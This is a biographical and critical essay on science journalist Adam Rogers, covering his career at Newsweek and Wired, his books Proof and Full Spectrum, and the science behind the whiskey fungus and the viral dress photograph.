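# Adam Rogers, science journalist: Newsweek, Wired, Business Insider and after

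## Training, Newsweek and editing at Wired

Adam Rogers is an American science journalist best known for two popular science books, *Proof: The Science of Booze* (2014) and *Full Spectrum* (2021), and a 2015 *Wired* article on why people disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph. He reported for *Newsweek* from about 1993 to 2002, worked at *Wired* from 2003 until about 2022, and then joined Insider, which later became Business Insider again. The company laid him off in May 2025 (Chris Roush, *Senior tech correspondent Rogers among the BI layoffs*, 2025). He has since written for *Scientific American*.

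### Pomona, Boston and Newsweek

Rogers, a native of Los Angeles, graduated in 1992 from Pomona College, a liberal-arts college in Claremont, California. He took a Bachelor of Science in science, technology and society, a field that studies research as a human activity shaped by institutions, money, politics and history. In a 2021 interview for Pomona College Magazine's *Book Talk*, he said the program amounted to "slightly more than half of a biology degree" plus a lot of history. He had had no formal scientific training since, and said he found himself out of his depth "all the time".

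He was being somewhat modest, but he also said that the history had turned out to matter and that somebody else had to point out he was still doing STS. STS is a fair description of much of his later work. Although half a biology degree does not equip a reporter to check a chemist's measurements, training in STS makes it natural to ask who needed a discovery, who paid for it and what people did with it afterwards. Those questions run through both of his books.

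After Pomona, he earned a master's degree in science journalism at Boston University and then joined *Newsweek*, at the time one of the two big American weekly newsmagazines. He stayed for eight or nine years, first in New York and later in the Washington bureau. He covered science, technology and medicine, including the internet as it reached the general public in the mid-1990s. He also developed a second beat, which he never really gave up, in what he called geek culture: science fiction, comic books and films with a lot of special effects.

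While reporting for *Newsweek* in the 1990s, Rogers came across titanium dioxide, the compound that makes most white things white, and it held his interest for two decades. Titanium itself is a light metal used in artificial hips and, in the example Rogers likes, Soviet-era submarines. Titanium dioxide, which has two oxygen atoms for each titanium atom, has a very high refractive index, so light bends sharply on entering it. In a fine powder, the grains bend and scatter light repeatedly until most of it comes back out towards the viewer. The powder looks white because the grains scatter all the colours of daylight about equally, and it covers well because little light reaches whatever lies beneath. Manufacturers put it in paint, paper, plastics, pills and some foods.

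The pigment was already decades old, so Rogers had no discovery to report, but it fascinated him that a single chemical could be everywhere and "essentially invisible", and yet also be a colour. "I couldn't shake that," he told Pomona College Magazine, and the idea led him to write *Full Spectrum*.

In 1999 and 2000 Rogers worked on *Newsweek*'s special issue on the presidential race. He followed Bill Bradley and Al Gore, who were competing for the Democratic nomination, and Hillary Clinton, who was running for the Senate in New York.

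It is not entirely clear how much science Rogers was still covering by the end of his time at *Newsweek*. When MIT News introduced him in May 2002, he was a general editor whose stories appeared mainly in the magazine's science and technology section. He was also freelancing for *New Scientist*, *National Wildlife* and *Wired*. But according to a 2015 profile published by Knight Science Journalism, a programme at MIT, he wrote a mix of news, technology and politics in Washington and spent relatively little time learning or writing about science. Both accounts can be true, since many stories in a technology section are about companies and laws. The 2015 account, however, comes from an interview with Rogers, and it better explains why he would want to take a year away from a settled job at a national magazine.

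### The year at MIT

The Knight Science Journalism fellowship pays working journalists to spend an academic year at MIT studying science instead of filing stories. They attend classes and lectures alongside the university's students. The National Association of Science Writers (NASW) reported that the fellowship paid $45,000 in the year after Rogers's, and described the programme as the only year-long academic one for journalists who specialise in science, medicine, technology or the environment.

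Rogers was in the fellowship's twentieth class, in 2002–2003. According to MIT News, a committee of four picked ten fellows, six from outside the United States. The group included a radio and television reporter from Kenya, a maker of science documentaries for British television and a writer who had published a memoir about Prozac. Two other fellows covered subjects close to his. Annalee Newitz wrote a column called "Techsploitation" for an alternative weekly in San Francisco, and Clive Thompson covered artificial intelligence for *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life. MIT housed the fellowship in its Program on Science, Technology and Society, so after a decade in newsrooms Rogers was back in the department of his first degree.

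Twelve years later, Rogers remembered the reading best. He visited independent bookshops in Boston and Cambridge, took home whatever caught his eye and read late into the night. He was "rediscovering what was great about trying to understand science," he told Knight Science Journalism. Urban ecology, city planning and the neuroscience of how people see colour came up repeatedly in the books and lectures.

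Rogers says he could quickly explain the photograph of the dress that spread across the internet in February 2015 because he had studied colour vision at MIT. The claim is plausible, though it appears in a profile by the programme that gave him the fellowship, and he was looking back over more than a decade. The titanium dioxide story also shows that he had been interested in colour for years before he went to MIT. He probably learned about the chemistry of pigments at *Newsweek* and about the eye and the brain at MIT. He needed the second to explain the dress and both to write *Full Spectrum*. City planning appeared in his work later, at Business Insider, where he wrote about a plan by technology investors to build a new city north of San Francisco.

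The fellowship also led to a job at *Wired*, the San Francisco magazine about technology and its effects. During the year he heard that the magazine wanted an editor who could handle science stories. By his account, it liked that he had spent time at MIT. It must also have helped that *Wired* had already published him as a freelancer.

### Wired

Sources give two dates for when Rogers joined Wired. His speaker biography for the 2013 meeting of ScienceWriters, an annual American conference, says 2004, while one for a 2016 event, on the scheduling site Sched, says 2003. The earlier date is better supported, because he learned of the opening during his fellowship, which ended in 2003.

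Rogers joined Wired as an editor, which changed his work a good deal. A magazine editor commissions articles, argues with the writers about what the story is, and reworks the drafts until the story holds together. As a senior editor, Rogers handled features, the long articles built on original reporting, about science, politics, and military and police technology. He was also one of the editors of Start and Play, two sections in the front-of-book, the short items and columns that come before the features.

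He kept writing on the side, covering stem-cell research funding, online scientific journals, the stage machinery of Cirque du Soleil and the deeper meaning of the film *Tron*. He also continued to cover geek culture after moving west. When Gary Gygax, the creator of the game Dungeons & Dragons, died in March 2008, the New York radio station WNYC had Rogers on air to discuss Gygax's legacy.

In 2007 Rogers was also a writer and on-air correspondent for *Wired Science*, the magazine's national television newsmagazine programme on PBS, the American public television network. He later hosted Storyboard, the magazine's podcast. In 2011 he won a major science-writing prize for "The Angels' Share", a *Wired* feature about a fungus that lives on whiskey fumes, and the subject led him to his first book.

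By the autumn of 2013 he was articles editor, in charge of the whole front-of-book, which had been newly redesigned with sections called Alpha, Ultra, Q, Gadget Lab and Infoporn. He top-edited them, giving the copy a senior edit after each section's own editor had finished. He also continued to edit features and took the editorial lead on *Wired*'s video. By 2015 he was working on the website's science coverage too, and he told Knight Science Journalism how that differed from a monthly magazine with a fixed number of pages: "It's never done. It's insatiable. So if I want to write, I write." The article on the dress came out of that arrangement.

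For the ScienceWriters meeting in October 2015, Rogers wrote a description of what he wanted from freelance writers. It is the most detailed account of how he thought as an editor. *Wired* would take almost any subject, he wrote, including gardening, sex and war, provided the story was about how science or technology was changing it. Short pieces ran from 250 to about 1,000 words, and features from 2,500 to 8,000. He thought proposals mostly failed because they offered a topic instead of a story. His example was the patent fight over CRISPR, a method of editing genes that rival institutions each claimed to own. He would reject a proposal to find out what was really going on in that fight ("I'd like to know that, too") but accept one to tell the story through the people doing the fighting. Similarly, an article on how awful deforestation in the Amazon is would fail, but one about people carrying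 out the single good idea for stopping it might succeed.

Writers also had to explain why a piece belonged in *Wired* in particular and what part of the future it shed light on. The thing at the centre of the piece had to exist "as more than a render", a render being a computer-generated picture that companies use to advertise products they have not yet built. He wrote that the rocket engine had to ignite and the genetically modified organism had to have a pulse.

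The last condition is a good filter against hype, which technology magazines have often needed. The demand for "answers, not questions" is more debatable. Much of science consists of questions nobody can yet answer, and an editor who buys only stories with people and an outcome in them will tend to pass over the slow and unresolved parts, or wait for someone to build a story around. Rogers accepted that limitation because, as he later told Pomona College Magazine, he could not assume that readers knew what he was talking about, so he had to pull them into a story and give them reasons to keep going before he explained anything. He said that ten years earlier he would have held the writer wholly responsible for being understood. By 2021 he thought schools and the wider society shared that responsibility, because so few people learn who scientists are or how anyone decides that one claim is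 more likely to be true than another.

His own features from the period mostly follow the advice. Longform, a site that recommended long magazine articles, chose two of them. The first, from 2014, is set aboard a cruise for nerds nominally captained by the singer-songwriter Jonathan Coulton. The second, from June 2018, is about Burt Dorman, who says that mainstream science missed its chance at an AIDS vaccine that would have saved 35 million lives, and who wants another try. Dorman, a man with a difficult goal and a grievance, is the kind of protagonist the guidelines call for. But no working AIDS vaccine existed in 2018, so in the terms Rogers had set for other people, the organism did not yet have a pulse. This kind of story can also persuade readers beyond what the evidence supports, since those who spend twenty minutes reading about a dissenter tend to root for him, whatever his critics'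 reasons.

Some time after 2016 Rogers became deputy editor, a post that at most magazines means helping the editor-in-chief run the staff and decide what goes into each issue. His last job at *Wired* was senior correspondent, which meant reporting and writing under his own name, with no section to fill. He had that title by March 2021, when the Podchaser listing for Pomona's podcast used it to introduce him. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, still billed him as deputy editor for a talk that May, probably from an old note, since Talking Biz News also gives senior correspondent as his final position at the magazine. He had been there for 18 years when Insider hired him, again as a correspondent, to cover technology.

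## The whiskey fungus and Proof: The Science of Booze

*Wired* published Rogers's feature on the whiskey fungus in June 2011, while he was still working mainly as an editor. Its title, "The Angels' Share", is the distillers' name for the part of a spirit that evaporates from the barrel as it ages. The feature won that year's Kavli Science Journalism Award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Part of it reappears in the chapter on ageing in his 2014 book, *Proof*.

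### The black stain at Lakeshore

Hiram Walker, a distillery in Windsor, Ontario, ages its whiskey in a large complex of warehouses in nearby Lakeshore. Around 2001, people living around the complex were complaining about a black growth on their walls and belongings. They blamed the warehouses because they could smell alcohol in the air. According to The Whiskey Wash's *Baudoinia*, the distillery's research director, David Doyle, was the first person to call a microbiological testing company that James Scott had just founded in his apartment. Scott was a mycologist, a scientist who studies fungi, with a new PhD from the University of Toronto.

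Scott had trouble isolating the fungus. To identify a mould, a mycologist normally spreads a sample on a dish of nutrient jelly and waits for separate colonies to form. At Lakeshore, common "weed" moulds had settled on top of the black crust, and they grew much faster than the black fungus. After four weeks, a colony of the fungus is at most a centimetre across, and the weeds have taken over the dish. Because the fungus seemed to grow only where the air contained alcohol, Scott added about a shot of whiskey to each litre of jelly. The fungus then grew fast enough for him to isolate it.

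Once he had a pure culture, he found that the species already had a name. Antonin Baudoin, a French pharmacist, reported the black growth on distillery walls in Cognac in 1872, and in 1881 two other Frenchmen described it as *Torula compniacensis*, after the town. They had put it in the wrong genus, the level of classification just above the species, and hardly anyone had studied it since. Its DNA showed that it was more closely related to fungi that live inside porous rocks in Antarctica, but it didn't fit any existing genus. Scott, Untereiner and colleagues (2007) created a new one in *Baudoinia, a new genus to accommodate Torula compniacensis*, naming it after the pharmacist. One of the five authors is a D. Doyle, presumably the man from the distillery. If so, a company with a stake in the answer contributed to the paper, although the answer was unfavourable to the company because the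 neighbours had been right about the fumes.

The fungus can use ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, as a source of carbon. Ethanol vapour also prompts its spores to germinate and triggers proteins that protect its cells from heat, which helps it survive on a roof that heats up by day and cools at night. Nobody has worked out how the vapour does this. Scott told Science Friday's *Whiskey Distillery On The Rocks After Fungus Spreads* (2023) that the fungus grows without ethanol in the laboratory, and probably in nature too. The vapour probably helps mostly by giving the fungus an advantage over faster-growing moulds that would otherwise crowd it out. The fungus also grows around large bakeries, because yeast makes ethanol in rising dough and the ovens vent it.

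Scott and a larger team reclassified the fungus in 2015, after Rogers wrote about it. They compared DNA from samples collected around the world and split the fungus into five species. *Baudoinia compniacensis* now refers only to the French species. The Lakeshore fungus is *Baudoinia panamericana*, and its reference specimen is a piece of spruce bark that Scott collected there in March 2002. The same species has turned up on a whisky barrel in Scotland, so the trade in used barrels may be spreading it.

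In *Adam Rogers Shadows a Fungus Detective*, Rogers told the science writer Ed Yong (2011) how he had put the story together. He had come across Scott while searching aimlessly online one night, but sat on the idea for months because the puzzle had been solved years earlier and he did not think it was a story. When he needed something for a pitch meeting, he presented Scott as a "mycological consulting detective", a Sherlock Holmes whom distillers call in. The other editors loved it. Rogers then spent three days of about twelve hours each with Scott in the Canadian winter and filled two notebooks.

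Rogers liked Scott partly because Scott was a throwback who preferred to collect fungi in the field and describe them by how they look. All of Rogers's early drafts had a long paragraph on how Scott made his own tungsten needle, with a tip a thousandth of a millimetre wide, to pick out single spores. Rogers fought to keep it, but it slowed the story and his editor finally told him to cut it. Scott's old-fashioned approach makes him an appealing character but somewhat misrepresents how the fungi were finally classified, because the five species look so alike that the 2015 team had to tell them apart by their DNA.

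The story also lacked an ending. Rogers had told the meeting that the fungus might play a part in making whiskey, which turned out to be wrong, and Scott never discovered how the fungus works. Rogers's boss objected to both. Rogers replied that the interesting part of science is what people do not yet know, and the magazine ran the piece. In 2015, by contrast, he demanded "answers, not questions" from freelancers. He might have said that the feature does answer one question, what the black stuff is, and that this let him leave another open.

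Rogers also admitted to a small deception in the final scene, where Scott clips a sample from a branch near the distillery. It was Rogers who jumped out of the car and cut it, at Scott's request, while they both watched for security guards. He gave the act to Scott to keep himself out of the story, and told Yong he thought that was okay. The change doesn't affect the science, but he told readers something he knew had not happened, and he could have stayed out of the scene by leaving out the branch.

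### From sugar to spirit

By his own account, Rogers had become "the snottiest of snotty bar know-it-alls" before he thought of writing a book. Three fellow science writers suggested it over dinner, according to the Kirkus Reviews profile *Adam Rogers*. The book, *Proof: The Science of Booze*, came out in June 2014. Its eight chapters follow the order of making and drinking alcohol: yeast, sugar, fermentation, distillation, ageing, smell and taste, body and brain, and hangover.

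Yeast is a single-celled fungus. When it has sugar and little or no oxygen, it gets its energy by splitting each molecule of glucose into two smaller molecules. It then strips carbon dioxide from each of these and converts what remains into ethanol:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Fermenting 180 grams of glucose yields at most 92 grams of ethanol and 88 grams of carbon dioxide, so nearly half the sugar's weight becomes gas. Ethanol is poisonous to many of the microbes that compete with yeast for sugar. In the book's introduction, which appears with WNYC's *The Science of Booze* (2014), Rogers calls ethanol a chemical weapon and says its action on human brains is a side effect.

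People brewed for thousands of years without knowing any of this, and chemists in the nineteenth century argued over what caused fermentation. Louis Pasteur argued in 1857 that living organisms did, while Justus von Liebig held that it was ordinary chemistry that needed no organisms. Both were partly right, because yeast does the fermenting but uses enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions. Eduard Buchner showed in 1897 that these enzymes keep working in juice pressed from dead cells. Rogers traces biochemistry, and eventually biotechnology, to that insight.

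Yeast can use the sugar in grapes directly, but rice and barley store their sugar as starch, long chains that brewer's yeast cannot digest until enzymes cut them up. Barley makes these enzymes when it sprouts, while sake brewers get them from another fungus, *Aspergillus oryzae*. In their review of *Proof*, Santiago-Blay and Lugemwa (2016) pick out Rogers's story of Jokichi Takamine, a Japanese entrepreneur in the United States who worked with that fungus, got rich and paid for the cherry trees in Washington.

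Fermentation alone rarely takes a drink much past 15% alcohol, because the ethanol eventually stops the yeast. Distillation can make a stronger drink because ethanol is more volatile than water, boiling at about 78°C rather than 100°C. When a distiller heats a mixture of the two, the vapour contains a larger share of ethanol than the liquid did. The distiller then cools the vapour and collects what condenses. In a traditional Scottish pot still, the first distillation turns a beer of about 8% alcohol into a liquid of 20 to 25%, and the second brings it to around 70%.

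Other molecules evaporate too, and much of the distiller's skill is deciding which to keep. Rogers writes that the metal and shape of a still change the taste. One reason is that copper reacts with some unpleasant compounds and removes them. He credits alchemists of about 2,000 years ago with inventing the still. Santiago-Blay and Lugemwa add that Maria of Alexandria, its traditional inventor, may not have existed and that the archaeological evidence goes back only to the Middle Ages.

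New spirit is colourless and fairly harsh. In an oak barrel it dissolves flavour and colour out of the wood, and its components react with the wood and with one another. Rogers reports that Japanese oak makes a spicier whisky than American oak. Ageing whisky in a warehouse ties up money for years, so distillers would love to speed it up. Rogers met one family who played loud dubstep to their barrels to increase the whisky's contact with the wood.

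A barrel of whisky ageing in Scotland typically loses 2% of its contents a year. If it starts with 200 litres, after twelve years it holds 200 × 0.98¹², or about 157 litres. The missing 43 litres, more than a fifth of the original, are the angels' share. At 5% a year, which is plausible in a hot climate, only 108 litres would remain. The barrel loses both alcohol and water, in proportions that depend on the humidity, so the whisky's strength also changes. At the lower rate, a warehouse with 10,000 such barrels loses around 40,000 litres in the first year, and the houses at Lakeshore were downwind of vapour on this scale.

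### In the drinker

Ethanol evaporates easily and dissolves many substances that water does not, so it carries aromas up into the nose, where the brain gets most of what people call taste. These flavours are harder to describe. Rogers tells how the economist Richard Quandt challenged professional wine critics in "On Wine Bullshit", and contrasts the critics with Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist who studies flavour by more disciplined methods. Santiago-Blay and Lugemwa support the sceptics by citing a 2001 experiment by Frédéric Brochet at the University of Bordeaux. He gave 54 tasters two glasses of the same white wine, one of them dyed red, and they described the dyed one in terms used for red wine.

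Expectation also affects drunkenness. Rogers visited a University of Washington laboratory set up as a bar, where the psychologist Alan Marlatt had hidden ethanol in drinks so that his subjects could not detect it. Researchers can separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one has drunk it by giving some people alcohol without their knowledge and letting others wrongly think they are drinking it.

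Ethanol's route through the body is fairly well known. It passes from the gut to the liver, where an enzyme turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic and which Rogers calls "a bastard." Some of the ethanol gets past the liver and crosses easily into the brain. Rogers told Deborah Kalb (2014), in *Q&A with author Adam Rogers*, that it depresses the brain's own ability to restrain people, which is why a depressant can make a party louder. He was most surprised to find in his research that, despite a huge literature, nobody could give the complete mechanism or say for certain which receptors ethanol acts on.

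Scientists knew even less about hangovers. On the radio programme *Fresh Air*, in NPR's *Seeking Proof Why We Feel Terrible After Too Many Drinks* (2015), Rogers listed dehydration first among the explanations that recent research had overturned. Most people still blame it, and alcohol does make drinkers lose water by suppressing a hormone that limits urination. Inflammation is a better candidate. In highlights from the same interview, New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reports that Rogers compared hangovers to flu, in which the immune system's response causes much of the misery. He said only that a hangover *can* be such a response. Symptoms vary a lot from person to person, and researchers had only just begun to agree on terms for them.

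Rogers could only guess why the field was so small. Some researchers suspected that public funders did not want to pay for a drug that might encourage drinking. He and some friends ran their own trial, getting very drunk and testing reputed hangover cures, which he later called a stupid idea. The trial could not have settled much, because it had only a few participants and they knew what they had taken.

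Nobody has found a hangover cure since then either. Rogers later told Danielle Venton, for *So It's New Year's Eve. Can You Prevent That Hangover?*, that no known food eaten beforehand lets people drink as much as they like without a hangover. He said one molecule from *Hovenia*, the oriental raisin tree, seemed to reduce the effects, but nobody had done the human trials needed to show how it works or how to take it.

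### The thesis and the reviews

Rogers argues that fermentation was one of the first natural processes people learned to control. It long predates humans, but about 10,000 years ago people began to manage it, and in his account they domesticated yeast much as they had domesticated dogs and cattle. Distillation then gave them something that nature does not supply. He calls the result "civilization in a glass".

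The book's bolder version of this claim is that people settled down and farmed in order to make beer. Rogers acknowledges that archaeologists disagree about whether beer or bread came first, but a few lines later he calls alcohol the apotheosis of human life on earth. His main argument holds whether or not beer came first, because it relies only on the long record of brewers and distillers improving a process they did not understand, and the book gives plenty of examples. His fungus story usefully qualifies that argument, since the distillers who controlled the yeast inside their buildings were unintentionally feeding another fungus outside.

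Reviewers mostly enjoyed *Proof*. Kirkus Reviews (2014) praised its "lucidity, brisk enthusiasm and humor" in a starred review. Gregory Cowles, in *The New York Times*, felt the "seductive pull" of the science behind familiar drinks, but warned that the "pert, gee-whiz tone" might put some readers off. The warning is fair, since the introduction describes a sip of cold beer as the most important event in human history. Bustillos (2018), in a review published at MIT (*Book Review*), admired how Rogers hides the science inside stories but found the flow of information overwhelming at times. The blogger Keith (2015) wanted more on spirits other than whiskey, but conceded that this might be a bias towards rum.

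A more serious gap is addiction. Rogers acknowledged it in Gastropod's *The Hangover* (2020), calling addiction a huge problem but saying the book was about enjoyment and interest, with excess confined to the hangover chapter. An author can choose his subject, but a book that credits alcohol with so much of civilisation is lopsided when it leaves out most of the harm.

*Proof* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, says in *Meet Adam Rogers* that the book was a finalist for the PEN/E. O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award and won the IACP Award, a prize from a culinary association, for the best book on wine, beer or spirits. It also won the Gourmand Award for the best spirits book in the United States.

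## The dress and Full Spectrum

In early February 2015 Cecilia Bleasdale was looking for a dress to wear to her daughter's wedding. She photographed one in an English shop with her phone and sent the picture to her daughter. Bleasdale saw the dress's actual colors, blue with black lace, but her daughter saw white and gold. A friend of the daughter posted the picture on Tumblr, a blogging site, and on the evening of 26 February BuzzFeed turned it into a poll. Over the next 24 hours people sent 4.4 million tweets about the dress.

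Rogers did not think much of it at first. He told the design podcast 99% Invisible, in *Full Spectrum*, that he changed his mind when *Wired*'s executive editor said the dress was obviously white. Rogers saw blue, and each man looked at the other as if he were insane. He realised that the biggest story in the country that night was about the science of vision, and that every other science reporter would soon see this too.

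According to BuzzFeed News' *2/26* (2016), an oral history of the day, BuzzFeed's poll went up at 6:14 p.m. in New York. At 8:44 Rogers emailed the picture to Bevil Conway, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College who studies colour, and asked what colour it was. Conway said it consisted of brown and blue pixels, and Rogers told him those weren't the choices. Before they hung up, Rogers warned him that his next day would not be the same. Conway rolled his eyes, but the next day he gave ten interviews and had a colleague take his class. Rogers also spoke to Jay Neitz of the University of Washington, who had studied differences in colour vision for 30 years. Neitz told him this was "one of the biggest individual differences I've ever seen," a remark that Discover's *What Color Is This Dress?* repeated.

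Rogers's article on the neuroscience behind the disagreement, "The Science of Why No One Agrees on the Color of This Dress", eventually had 32.8 million unique views, about 85% as many as BuzzFeed's poll, which had 38.8 million. Conway's college, Wellesley, was delighted, but its *Wellesley Neuroscientist Provides Insight to WIRED and The Guardian on Color* (2015) misspelled Rogers's name and called him a blogger.

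### Colour constancy

Conway's explanation to Rogers rested on colour constancy, the visual system's correction for the colour of the light. At each wavelength, the light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on the surface multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects:

light reaching the eye = illumination × reflectance

The eye receives only the product, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. The brain must therefore estimate the illumination from the rest of the scene, or from experience, and discount it to find the surface's colour. Rogers describes the brain as subtracting the light, although in the formula it would divide.

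Some invented numbers illustrate how this could lead viewers of the photograph to see different colours. Suppose the cloth sends the eye 6 units of blue light for every 5 of yellow. A viewer who thinks the light in the shop is bluish, also 6 to 5, will conclude that the cloth reflects both equally and is white. A viewer who thinks the light is yellowish, say 4 to 5, will conclude that the cloth reflects one and a half times as much blue as yellow and is blue. Now suppose the lace sends 2 units of blue for every 3 of yellow. The first viewer will conclude that it reflects nearly twice as much yellow as blue, and will see it as gold. The second will conclude that it has hardly any colour, and will see it as black if they also think the light is strong.

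Neitz gave the example of a red Volkswagen he used to own. One night the only light on it came from the brake lights of the next car, and it looked white. Red paint reflects red light about as well as white paint does, so once his brain had discounted the red light, there was no colour left to assign to the car.

The brain can usually judge the lighting in a scene about right, but Bleasdale's photograph was a bad one that made this difficult. She took it at 3:30 on a winter afternoon as dusk was falling, and the top of the picture looks lit by daylight while the bottom looks lit by lamps. Its colours also range from blue to yellow, as daylight does over a day, so a viewer can easily attribute either colour to the light.

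### What the vision scientists found

*Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph* (Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway, 2015) was the first large study, and it came out within months. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway asked 1,401 people to name the dress's two colours in their own words, in case BuzzFeed's poll had forced people into two camps. Most still named one of the two familiar pairs, but 11% said blue and brown. When participants picked matching colours from a full range instead of naming them, their choices also clustered around those three combinations.

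Pascal Wallisch, a vision scientist at New York University, surveyed 13,417 people in two online surveys for *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (2017). Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues tested 52 young observers for *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* (2018). Chen and Sakurai surveyed 268 people online for *Would the Phenomenon of 'The Dress' Exist in Simple-Patterned Picture?* (2017).

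| Study | People | Blue and black | White and gold | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Wallisch, 2015 survey | 8,084 | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Wallisch, 2016 survey | 5,333 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Feitosa-Santana and colleagues | 52 | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| Chen and Sakurai | 268 | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Viewers clearly disagreed, but these figures can't show which side was in the majority. Wallisch asked people what they saw the first time, and people who later switch tend to switch towards the true colours. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues mostly showed the picture at 36% of its original size, and they found that fewer people see white and gold when the image is smaller.

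There is good evidence that the lighting people assume affects the colors they see. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress onto a model and tinted the whole scene, including her skin, either bluish or yellowish. Most of the 1,127 participants saw white and gold under the bluish tint and blue and black under the yellowish one. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black. When they scrambled the image to remove much of the information about lighting, the two groups' perceptions moved closer together. Wallisch found that people who believed the dress was in shadow, where light is bluer, were more likely to see white and gold, by about 20 percentage points in his first survey and 40 in his second.

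Wallisch's result is weaker than it looks, because someone who already sees a white dress in a picture full of blue pixels may well conclude that it is in shadow. Their belief about the lighting would then result from the colour they saw. The tinted scenes avoid this problem because the experimenters chose the lighting, but they show only that people agree when the lighting is obvious. The claim that people disagree about the original because they assume different lighting is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

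It is also unclear what lighting the blue-and-black camp assumes. Conway's group says they discount a warm, yellowish light. *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress* asked people to adjust a ball inserted into the photograph until it looked white. When the ball was in the foreground, people who saw a white dress made it bluer, as the theory predicts, but people who saw a blue dress tended to perceive a more neutral light. That fits Rogers's account on *99% Invisible*, in which one camp imagines a bright midday scene and the other imagines a dress in shade or late in the day.

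Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested that people assume the kind of light they are used to. Women and older people are more likely to be up early and see a lot of daylight, and both groups did report white and gold more often. The odds of reporting those colors rose by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had roughly 1.8 times the odds of a 30-year-old. The paper cites Rogers's article for the corresponding idea about night owls, who spend more time in lamplight.

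Wallisch tested this by asking people whether they were larks or owls. In both surveys, the more strongly people identified as larks, the more likely they were to see white and gold. However, he called the effect subtle in Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw “The Dress” Differently* (2017). He is a fairly extreme owl himself, yet he saw white and gold for four days, then blue and black ever after. The theory is also about the light a person has seen over a lifetime, which no survey can measure, and sleeping habits are only a crude proxy for it. Habitual daylight probably plays a part, but it would be a poor way to predict what any particular person sees.

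Other causes probably contribute. A twin study that Wallisch cites attributes about a third of the variation to genes. Some evidence also links more yellow pigment at the centre of the retina to seeing white and gold, although he considers the effect modest.

Conway's core idea held up well for something he told a journalist in an evening. Wallisch credits its first appearance to Rogers's article. A year later, Conway was more careful, telling BuzzFeed News that it was "just a hypothesis" that had quickly become the standard account. Rogers's later claim that the mind picks one version and sticks to it is too strong. Of the people in the first study who had seen the picture before, 45% said it had switched at least once, though only 3 of 28 switched when the researchers retested them a few days later.

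### Full Spectrum

Rogers had been interested in colour since middle school, when he held up a coloured square for a science project and asked his class what they saw. Most said red, but one said pink, he told Pomona College Magazine. His book *Full Spectrum: How the Science of Color Made Us Modern* came out in May 2021. In it, he uses the dress as a kind of Rosetta Stone for working out how the brain turns light into colour.

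His favourite experiment on the subject used the actual dress. Researchers hung it in a black room under adjustable LEDs and changed the mixture of wavelengths while keeping the light white to the eye. The eye has only three kinds of colour receptor, so different mixtures, called metamers, can look identical, but a dyed cloth can still reflect them differently. The researchers could therefore make the dress look white, blue or almost any other colour without visibly changing the lighting. Unlike the effect in the photograph, this one does not depend on what viewers assume, because the light coming off the cloth changes. Rogers later wrote about another peculiarity of LEDs, purple streetlights.

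The book argues that people learned to make colours and to understand them at the same time, and that this effort drove much of science. Working out what coloured light is made of led to physics, getting colour to stay on a surface required chemistry, and explaining how people see it required a science of the brain. Rogers's grandest version of the argument, quoted by Publishers Weekly, is that learning to capture colours was "the millennia-long process of becoming a thinking species".

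He starts with ochre, earth that owes its colour to iron compounds. Yellow ochre contains an iron oxide with water bound into it, and heating drives the water off and leaves red:

2 FeO(OH) → Fe₂O₃ + H₂O

At Blombos Cave in South Africa, archaeologists found a workshop where people ground ochre and mixed it into paint in abalone shells. Rogers said on the podcast that it was 80,000 years old, but the usual date, which Publishers Weekly also gives, is about 100,000. The workshop shows that people planned ahead and followed a recipe, but no one knows what they wanted the paint for.

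White pigments were harder to make. Painters relied on lead white from antiquity until the twentieth century. Traditionally, workers made it by leaving lead over vinegar in a heap of dung. The vinegar fumes and the carbon dioxide from the dung turned the metal into a white crust of lead carbonate, and the dust poisoned the people who scraped it off. Titanium dioxide, the pigment that had fascinated Rogers since his time at *Newsweek*, arrived early in the twentieth century. In *Adam Rogers—Full Spectrum* (2021), a note for the National Association of Science Writers, he attributed its success to a refractive index higher than that of almost any other white pigment.

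A little optics shows how much the index matters. When light meets a flat boundary between two clear materials head-on, the share that bounces back is

((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the two refractive indices. Linseed oil has an index of about 1.5. Chalk, at 1.6, reflects only 0.1% of the light at each boundary with the oil, which is why chalk in oil turns nearly transparent. Lead white, at about 2.0, reflects 2%, and the commonest form of titanium dioxide, at about 2.7, reflects 8%. Grains of pigment are too small for the formula to be exact, but the ranking is right, and light in a coat of paint crosses a great many boundaries.

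These cases support one half of Rogers's argument better than the other. Colour certainly spurred invention, but people often made things centuries before anyone understood them. The makers of lead white could no more explain it than the brewers in *Proof* could explain yeast.

A better example of the two advancing together is the glass flask. Medieval doctors diagnosed patients by the colour of their urine, using charts of round flasks in graded shades that Rogers presents as among the earliest colour wheels. Scholars in the Islamic world used similar globes filled with water as large models of raindrops. They could follow light as it bent on entering, reflected off the back and bent again on leaving, which is how a rainbow forms. They needed glassblowers who could make a good sphere to do the experiment.

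Rogers also points out that John Dalton studied colour blindness on the way to his atomic theory, and that James Clerk Maxwell studied colour on the way to electromagnetism. Both examples are true but prove less than he wants. Dalton, who was colour-blind himself, thought that the fluid in his eyes must be blue. A doctor found after his death that it wasn't, and Dalton's mistake had nothing to do with atoms. Curious people with few instruments often studied colour because it was right in front of them.

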